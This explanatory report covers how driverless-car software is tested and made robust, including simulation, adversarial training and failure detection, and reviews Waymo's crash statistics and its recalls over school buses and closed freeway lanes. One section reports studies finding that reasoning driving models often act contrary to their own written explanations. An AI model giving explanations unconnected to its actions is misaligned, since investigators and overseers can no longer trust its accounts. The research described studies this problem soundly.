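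When cars share the same software, one ordinary obstacle can stop many of them. Herger (2026) reports in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* that 23 Waymos queued behind one van in San Francisco in November 2026. The van was apparently double-parked, and the cars did not cross a double solid line to get past it. Some human drivers would also have waited, but 23 in a row probably would not have. Someone could have blocked the street deliberately by parking a van the same way.

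Some deceptions affect only machines. Drivers and residents may notice a missing stop sign and report the danger, but if somebody alters a sign so that only software misreads it, people see a stop sign with a few stickers and have no reason to call anyone.

On the other hand, a company can correct a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers would have to hear about a trick one by one. After a Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,800 robotaxis to update their software, according to CarPro (2026). Once it knew about a stickered sign, it could also update the software to handle that, and the attacker would have to start again.

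## Which methods make driving systems more robust to the unexpected?

A company can fix a weakness across its whole fleet with one update, but only after somebody has found it. To find weaknesses sooner, engineers fill simulators with rare or hostile traffic and train their models on the resulting failures. They also build cars that can cope when the driving model fails, for example by stopping or calling a person. Most of these methods address rare events, and few address strategic behaviour. Defences against malicious attacks work only against the attacks their designers planned for.

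### Making rare events common in a simulator

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in a simulator, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a car crashes whenever the van ahead brakes in a certain way, which happens on one drive in a million. Measuring that crash rate with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million simulated drives. If engineers program the van to brake that way on one drive in 100, they need only about 10,000 drives. This makes the braking 10,000 times too common, so they count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If they see 103 crashes in 10,000 drives, their estimate is 103 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1.03 crashes per million drives.

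In general, let $P(x_i)$ be the probability of drive $x_i$ in real traffic and $Q(x_i)$ its probability in the simulator, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After $n$ drives, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

This is right on average for any $Q$ that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. A single test can still be far off. Suppose a second fault, unknown to the engineers, also causes one crash per million drives, and the simulator doesn't make it more common. The true rate is then two per million. In 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 drives, the second fault never appears and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining test, it appears once, at nearly full weight, and the estimate is about 100 per million.

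Engineers need to know roughly where a car will fail before they can measure how often it fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a network to predict where failures would occur. A well-trained driving model fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it crashed more often, and assumed that it still had trouble in similar places. They tested the method in a racing simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall. In the median case, they needed about 1,000 drives to find a failure on randomly chosen tracks, but only five on the tracks the network rated riskiest.

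Measuring the failure rate was harder, because the test drives have to cover every kind of failure. The team needed 750 drives instead of 11,000 to estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. The method would not work if the finished model failed in ways its earlier versions never had. Repeating the old failures alone didn't help, because the finished model handled all the ones the team could repeat.

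*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to traffic. The simulated vehicles around the car drive as people do in recordings, except that at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, with a probability that a network has learned. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. The crashes it learns from are rare, so it faces the noise problem that Liu and Feng described. The team therefore deleted every moment at which a crash was not about to become possible and joined up the rest. In a trial where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 percent of time steps. The network learned the task from the remaining data but made no progress with the full set.

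On a simulated two-lane highway, measuring the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic and 91,000 with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with the trained vehicles, so the reduction would have been about ten times larger if every crash had carried equal weight, as in the example of the van. But some crashes counted for much more than others, which made the estimate less steady. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report that the method reduced the testing needed by factors of 1,000 to 100,000. They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles.

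A test that causes more crashes can give a worse estimate of the real crash rate. A simpler way of training the vehicles made crashes in the simulator more frequent, but the resulting estimate was too low, presumably because the vehicles had concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others.

The correction also depends on knowing how often each move happens in real traffic. If drivers cut in on driverless cars three times as often as they cut in on one another, a test based on recordings of human traffic will underestimate the resulting crashes by a factor of three. No weighting can account for events missing from the simulator, such as a mattress falling off a roof rack. A crash rate also doesn't measure needless caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which cites the *Nature* study, assesses how a car behaves as well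 as whether it crashes, and found that Autoware over-reacted to cut-ins.

### Training against an opponent

Engineers can also use dangerous traffic for adversarial training, in which one network controls another road user and is trained to make the car drive badly, while the car's own model learns to cope. This applies the worst-case formula of Mądry and colleagues to traffic, so the opponent changes how a road user behaves, for example by making a van swerve, instead of altering pixels. These changes must be limited, as they are for pixels.

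A car trained against an opponent that behaves dangerously far more often than real drivers do learns to be too cautious about rare events. Suppose slowing down for an oncoming car adds 2 seconds to the trip, and a collision is treated as equivalent to a million seconds of delay. Slowing down is worthwhile if the chance that the oncoming car swerves is above two in a million. If the real chance is one in ten million, the car should not slow down. But if it trained against an opponent that swerves in one encounter out of ten, it will slow down for every oncoming car. On a street with 30 oncoming cars, this adds a minute to the trip, prevents almost no collisions, and gives other drivers more opportunities to exploit the car's caution.

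*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps its opponent close to real traffic. If $P(y)$ is the natural probability that another vehicle follows path $y$, and $J(y)$ is the total reward that the car earns when it does, the ideal opponent chooses $y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) \;\propto\; P(y)\, e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

The first factor favours plausible paths and the second favours harmful ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets the balance between them. Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is:

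| Path of the other vehicle | Natural chance | Car's reward | Chance with $\tau = 5$ | Chance with $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 99.9% | 50 | 99.3% | 1.4% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.1% | 40 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Steers head-on into the car | 1 in a billion | 0 | 1 in 46,000 | 98.4% |

At the higher temperature, the car gets seven times as much practice with sharp cut-ins as it would in ordinary traffic. At the lower temperature, nearly every vehicle rams the car, so it learns little about anything else. In the paper's experiments, a moderate temperature produced better drivers than either always choosing the most harmful path or using a very high temperature, which made the opponent hardly hostile.

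The opponent proposes several paths for each scene, and a quick geometric calculation estimates how well the car would do against each. Training makes the opponent more likely to choose the more harmful path in a pair. The system repeats the ranking as the car improves, so the opponent moves on to new weaknesses. Because the car's reward includes progress, the opponent can also lower it by leaving the car stuck at a junction.

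Averaged over six training algorithms, cars trained only in replayed traffic crashed in 20.9 percent of replayed scenes and 37.4 percent of scenes with the new opponent. Cars trained against the opponent crashed in 15.9 and 28.9 percent, respectively. They also completed more of their routes, so extra caution doesn't explain the improvement. In rare scenes selected from real recordings, near misses fell from 90 to 63 percent. These relative gains are useful, but a car that crashes in one of every six ordinary scenes is far from ready for public roads, and the method does not yet work with camera images.

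*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) also starts from human behaviour. It trains a model to imitate recorded drivers, then uses reinforcement learning to make its driving more dangerous. The paper reports a 44 percent gain in efficiency over its baseline.

Self-play removes the need to design an opponent. Every car in the simulator runs the same model, which learns as each car tries to reach its own destination. Apple's GIGAFLOW (2025) covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres this way without recordings of human drivers. The resulting model averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

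Of all these methods, self-play comes closest to reproducing strategic behaviour, because the other cars respond to the ego vehicle for their own advantage. But they pursue only the goals the programmers rewarded, so the simulator leaves out people who provoke a car to make a funny video, or who have learned from a year of watching the same taxis that they will stop. A population of identical learners may also settle on customs that people don't share, such as who goes first where a street narrows.

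Training on altered inputs is meant to protect against deliberate attacks, but a defence that works against weak attacks can fail against stronger ones. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared several training methods in simulation while an attacker made small changes to the driving model's inputs. At the smallest change, 0.01 on the paper's scale, every method coped with denser traffic. At 0.03, three ordinary reinforcement learning methods began to perform worse. With still larger changes, the success rate of one method designed for robustness fell from about 80 percent to below 10 percent in dense traffic. The paper's own method held up better, with a success rate about 10 percent above the next best method's at 0.05.

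### Finding and generating rare scenes

Mobileye's approach is to look for the car's weaknesses in recordings and give each one a name. The company argues that noise from everyday scenes drowns out rare ones during training. In response, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose an objective they call scenario boosting:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G(s)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

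Here $s$ is a scenario that can be described in words, such as a fallen motorcycle rider facing traffic, and $G(s)$ produces many variations on it. Training concentrates on the scenario with the highest average loss, no matter how rarely it occurs.

Scenario boosting averages the loss within each scenario, which protects it from bad data. Suppose one mislabeled recording has a loss of 1.0, while 49 similar recordings with correct labels have a loss of 0.01 each, and the model also does badly on fallen motorcyclists, with an average loss of 0.8. A method that trained on the single worst example would focus on the mislabeled recording. Scenario boosting prioritizes the motorcyclists, because the group containing the mislabeled recording has an average loss of only 0.03.

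Meteor, a software agent built on a vision-language model, examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggested that the driving model recognised a person only when the head, torso and legs were all visible. Meteor then searched an index of Mobileye's recordings for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "draped clothing person". If the driving model does significantly worse than usual on the scenes it finds, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes them on for training. When the recordings run out, a generative model produces more scenes, including versions at night or in snow.

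This method systematically finds families of related failures, which matter because one fix may then address many kinds of surprise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and call the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools. But they define a reproducible error as one that the agent can name, and some errors have no convenient name. For instance, the model that left the road because of its own record of recent turning did so in ordinary scenes. The search also starts from failures on data that Mobileye already has. The essay gives examples of what Meteor finds, but no before-and-after crash rates or test scores.

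Other companies generate scenes that none of their cars has recorded. Waymo's World Model, which the company presented in February 2026, produces matching camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers still have to think of the event first, and a car that handles a generated elephant may still fail when a real one moves differently.

Dashcam videos are a cheaper source of rare scenes. Drivers have filmed a vast number of odd events, but with a single forward-facing camera, whereas driving models take input from several. In July 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues released a system (*OpenLongTail*) that reconstructs the car's movement from such a video and generates the missing side and rear views. To test whether the generated views are good enough to learn from, they used them to train NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo R1 further, then ran it in closed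 loop on 53 rare events, including roadworks and unusual vehicles, and scored its driving from 0 to 1.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random recordings, plus rare scenes with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random recordings, plus rare scenes with real views | 0.764 | 0% |
| As in the third row, plus Waymo scenes with generated views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

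Ordinary recordings, chosen at random, account for 85 percent of the headline improvement from 0.534 to 0.748. The rare scenes added only 0.032, which is a small difference for a test of this size. The finding that generated views worked almost as well as real ones is more convincing, and it would make a great deal of dashcam video usable.

More data didn't always help. Adding Waymo's scenes improved the scores for cyclists, roadworks and unusual vehicles, but the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the test contains many intersections where a person or a row of cones directs traffic, while Waymo's recordings contain few.

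### Models that explain themselves

Advocates of reasoning models hope that common sense can help cars handle situations they have never encountered, as it helps a driver who sees a mattress fall off a roof rack for the first time. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A system that knew a child may follow a ball would slow down before any child appeared. Large language models have learned such knowledge from text, so engineers train models that handle both images and language to describe the scene and the planned action in words before planning a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models do this. Yu and colleagues consider the slowness of this reasoning a fundamental problem, because a car has to react within milliseconds.

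There is good evidence that explanations help during training. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of difficult driving from the logs of the robotaxi developer Motional. They kept a clip only if the unusual thing in it had changed how the car drove. An AI model drafted explanations of where everything was, why the car did what it did, and what would have happened if it had acted differently. People then checked these explanations.

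The team then trained the same driving model with and without the explanations. With them, its planning score rose from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, and its average distance from the recorded path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. But the test was open-loop, and half of the score for a safe plan could come from its resemblance to what the human driver did.

The model wrote no explanations during these tests. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that reasoned in words before planning. It scored 70.23, while a version with the same kind of training that planned directly scored 70.91. The reasoning version also took 1.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.2, and a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in the extra time.

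Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether the paths that driving models planned matched their written reasoning. Their data set, KITScenes LongTail, has a thousand scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A small program extracted up to four steering and acceleration actions from each model's text, and the team compared these with the planned path. They also scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with 4 for a safe path that ignored the navigation instruction.

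Finally, they had a simple motion program carry out the written actions in place of the model's own path. For seven of the ten models they tested, the results were:

| Model | Scenes in which the path matched every written action | Score of the model's own path | Score of the written actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
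| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Even the most consistent model failed to follow its own text in half of the scenes. The standard is strict, since a model that followed each of four actions 84 percent of the time would match all four only half the time. But Alpamayo 2 matched only 56 percent of individual actions, so the strict standard doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

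For eight of the ten models, the written actions scored better than the paths. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models mostly choose sensible actions but fail to turn them into movement, a problem that a conventional motion program could fix. The two Alpamayo models are exceptions. They drove best, and when their paths differed from their written actions, the paths were usually right.

The text also had little influence on the driving. When the team hid the Alpamayo models' reasoning from the part that plans the path, the models' scores rose very slightly. When the team made the reasoning nonsensical, the paths remained largely sensible. The written reasoning therefore can't be why the best reasoning models did better than the older end-to-end models, which scored only 2.74 to 3.52. Their training is a likelier reason, which would fit the nuReasoning results. After a crash, an investigator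 may get a fluent explanation from the car that has little to do with why it steered as it did.

### Noticing trouble and recovering from it

If some surprises will always get through, the car needs a way to detect when it is in trouble. A novelty detector compares the current scene with the training data, or measures the model's uncertainty about which of several plans to follow. False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is beyond the car's abilities, and a detector catches every such scene but also raises an alarm in one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes. About 100 out of every 101 alarms will then be false. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms, but would also miss real trouble. Measuring uncertainty may also fail when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer, such as when it mistakes a painted wall for an open road.

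The alarm's usefulness also depends on how the car responds to it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compared several supervisors that could each overrule the end-to-end model SparseDriveV2 while it was driving. It tested them on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that pairs standard simulated routes with altered ones.

| Supervisor | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Brakes when another road user is too close | 69.5 | 55.6% |
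| Adjusts the speed but keeps to the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Slows down when the model is undecided | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The three simple supervisors slightly raised the driving score but made the car less likely to finish its route cleanly. In one case, the car braked for an obstacle and stayed stopped until time ran out.

In AutoAgent0, a second perception system checks for anything the driving model may have missed, and a program with fixed rules rejects any path that looks unsafe. If it rejects them all, a language model picks a fallback manoeuvre from a small library, such as creeping forward, going round the obstacle or reversing. The rules then check that manoeuvre too, and if they reject it, the language model can use the reason for the rejection to try again.

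Adding the parts one at a time showed what each contributed. SparseDriveV2 alone had 0.445 collisions per route. Rejecting unsafe paths reduced this to 0.095, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4 to 60.0 percent, because the car had no better option than to slow down or stop. With the second perception system, collisions fell to 0.05 and success rose to 74 percent. The recovery manoeuvres then raised success to 83.4 percent, but collisions nearly tripled, to 0.145 per route, because a car that tries to get past an obstacle sometimes hits something it would have avoided by staying still.

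Part of the improvement may come from better perception of this benchmark's obstacles, because the team trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary objects. The car can also recover only by using manoeuvres in the library, and in tight spaces it often found none that fitted and stayed where it was. Each decision by the language model takes seconds, which is acceptable when the car is stuck behind a lorry but too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road.

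### Stopping, and asking for help

Stopping is the usual last resort, and it works well at low speed on a quiet street. On a freeway it can cause the crash it is meant to prevent. A driver travelling at 110 km/h who notices a stationary car 100 metres ahead covers 46 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Braking as hard as possible, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 58 metres, so the driver hits the car at nearly 30 km/h, and would hit it much faster after a moment's inattention. A stopped car can also block a fire engine or stand on a railway crossing. In those places the car must keep driving for a while with whatever still works, which is much harder to build than an emergency brake.

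A company can avoid some of these situations by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive, for instance by taking them off freeways. This is the most dependable remedy for a known weakness because the cars no longer face the situations that expose it, even if the model doesn't improve. But people can still do unexpected things on the remaining streets, and each restriction makes the service less useful.

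For situations that no training set covers, Koopman's remedy is a car that asks a remote assistant. Four conditions have to hold at the same time for that to work:

1. The car recognises that it needs help.
2. It recognises this early enough to stay safe until the answer arrives.
3. The connection works and an assistant is free.
4. The assistant can see enough of the scene to give the right answer.

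A car that confidently misreads a scene fails the first condition, so it never calls the remote assistant. The second condition fails in sudden danger, because no assistant could answer within the one second the car has at the crossing. Remote assistance is therefore best suited to problems that can wait, such as the empty bag in the road or an unclear diversion.

The third condition can fail for a whole fleet at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs a minute of help every two hours. On average about eight assistants are busy, so a team of 15 will rarely keep a car waiting. Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car needs a minute of help after every five minutes of driving. The 15 assistants can answer 15 calls a minute, so they need 67 minutes to help all 1,000 cars. For every five minutes of driving, each car waits about an hour, quite possibly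 in the middle of a junction. The company would need about 170 assistants to avoid the queue. The power cut may also have disrupted the mobile network.

No company will keep 170 people on duty all year to handle one bad night. It makes more sense to program the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and cross without requesting help. Engineers can write that rule in advance because they know power cuts happen. An unforeseen problem could fill the queue of requests just as fast, and the cars would have no rule for it.

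## What have driverless fleets shown so far?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and they crashed far less often than people do in the same areas. But they kept making a few mistakes, such as passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, even after Waymo updated the software to prevent them.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Some of the counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

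| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
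| Injury crash in which one vehicle hit the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury crash with only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Every crash counts, whoever was at fault. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo reported minor injuries.

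Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end crashes. The figures don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, which can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. The fleet's true average over this distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes, so the real reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate is higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49.

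### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. A taxi company goes where its customers are, though, and busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by its own mileage there:

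$$B = \sum_j w_j\, b_j$$

Here $b_j$ is the human crash rate in area $j$, $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, and $B$ is the benchmark. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. A robotaxi with a rate of 4 would look worse than the average human driver but be safer than people driving the same mix of streets.

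The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so it counts human-driven vehicles the same way. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

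NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. The benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag crashes aren't adjusted this way, so they may understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

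The comparison with human drivers has other limits. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas has much snow. Some of the human drivers are drunk, tired or distracted, and many have older cars. Waymo would probably have a smaller advantage over sober, attentive drivers in new cars, but nobody records how far such drivers travel, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

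Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their most recent paper there covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The company has since applied the method to the remaining miles. It also releases its list of crashes and its mileage by area, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

### Deaths, other companies and new software

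Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its comparison doesn't show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths. The mileage is only now becoming large enough to tell. At the national rate that RAND used, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it couldn't obtain the police report.

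If none was fatal, the record was about 4 million miles short of the 275 million in RAND's calculation, a gap the fleet covers in roughly a week. If one was fatal, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a 21 percent chance of doing at least as well. RAND's rate is also only a rough standard for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

The figures cover only Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its mileage by area. NHTSA requires every American operator of automated driving systems to report its crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires that mileage data. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said he hoped other companies would publish it too. Raw crash counts mislead because operators must report even slight contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with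 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing Tesla with Waymo by number of reports would therefore show little about safety. A Chinese company's cars in China would have to be compared with Chinese drivers on the same streets.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, shares Koopman's concern that software changes make data from older miles less informative, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. He also thinks beating human drivers is only a starting point, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

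Waymo's own figures partly resolve the concern about older miles. In a worked example, Waymo gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If those were its earliest miles, the next 200 million brought about 46 more, or 0.23 per million. The mix of cities also changed, so better software may not fully explain the drop. Waymo reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at 220 million. On average, the newer software has been at least as safe as the old. But an average can hide a fault that appears in only one situation, and a 2025 software update introduced a fault of this kind.

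### School buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving past one (Wessling, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, 2025). The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

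Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes judged that a car correctly stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way while children could still have been crossing.

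Engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, formally recorded a repair that Waymo had already made. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

School districts counted more incidents. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin district listed 19 and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so (Topka). The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports a later CBS count of 20 in Austin and at least six in Atlanta. These totals are consistent with Waymo's 12, because police don't ticket every violation. Koopman cites the Austin district's failed attempt to help train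 the cars.

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

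Here the car stopped in good time and called for help, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The incident supports Reimer's remark to Sataua that driverless services still depend on many people behind the scenes.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had fixed its vehicles' school bus violations. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported the inquiry on 9 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the recall update. The total number of incidents is redacted in the public version of the document.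 Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

A majority of incidents after the update shows that it didn't solve the problem, but it could still have reduced the monthly rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the following year included about nine months of school. Suppose NHTSA identified 100 incidents. If 60 came after the update, the monthly rate fell from 20 to about 7. If 95 came after it, the rate rose from 2.5 to more than 10. The fleet's growth complicates the comparison further.

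### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By the following November, it had twice withdrawn its driverless cars from freeways nationwide because the cars kept entering roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
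| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| By 18 November | Waymo pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide |
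| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of all 4,488 vehicles |

The entries for April to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one couple's Waymo sped through a construction zone in May while police pursued it.

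In June, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of roadworks, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and gave remote assistants more scope to help. By the autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the October and November counts from the new recall documents. Wilkins adds that the update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

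Some of the published dates and numbers conflict. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Sataua says it brought rides back gradually from late July. Both could be right if the cars first drove without passengers. Sataua also dates an incursion by three cars near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, to 5 November. Rivers places an incursion by three cars on the day before a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars in San Francisco, which fits 9 November better. The date matters because only an incursion after 6 November is evidence against that day's update, and the recall documents do record three after that date. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, which is the same as the June figure.

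California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the roadworks and the incident with the patrol cars, in which the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. The order will stand until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 30 November, the company had no permanent remedy, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

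Two other recalls followed a similar pattern. The empty Waymo that drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road in San Antonio in April had first detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a risk of flooding, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. The second recall of 19 November concerned police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

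### Long tail, training or design?

School buses and roadworks are common, and nobody was trying to trick the cars. In most of these incidents, a stop arm, a row of cones, an officer's hand or a line of patrol cars had temporarily replaced the usual rule. Koopman's construction worker with a portable stop sign presents the same difficulty. The failures could come from the long tail, poor training or a design mistake, and there is evidence for each.

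Waymo says that its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances, which suggests that these failures belong to the long tail of rare situations. The history of the repairs supports this. Waymo made changes after the incidents in Phoenix, but they didn't prevent those in the Bay Area, and a second set of changes didn't prevent those in the autumn. If two surprises are of the same kind only when one fix would resolve both, then "closed lane" covers several kinds. The cars may have failed each time because they met a new arrangement of cones, signs and traffic.

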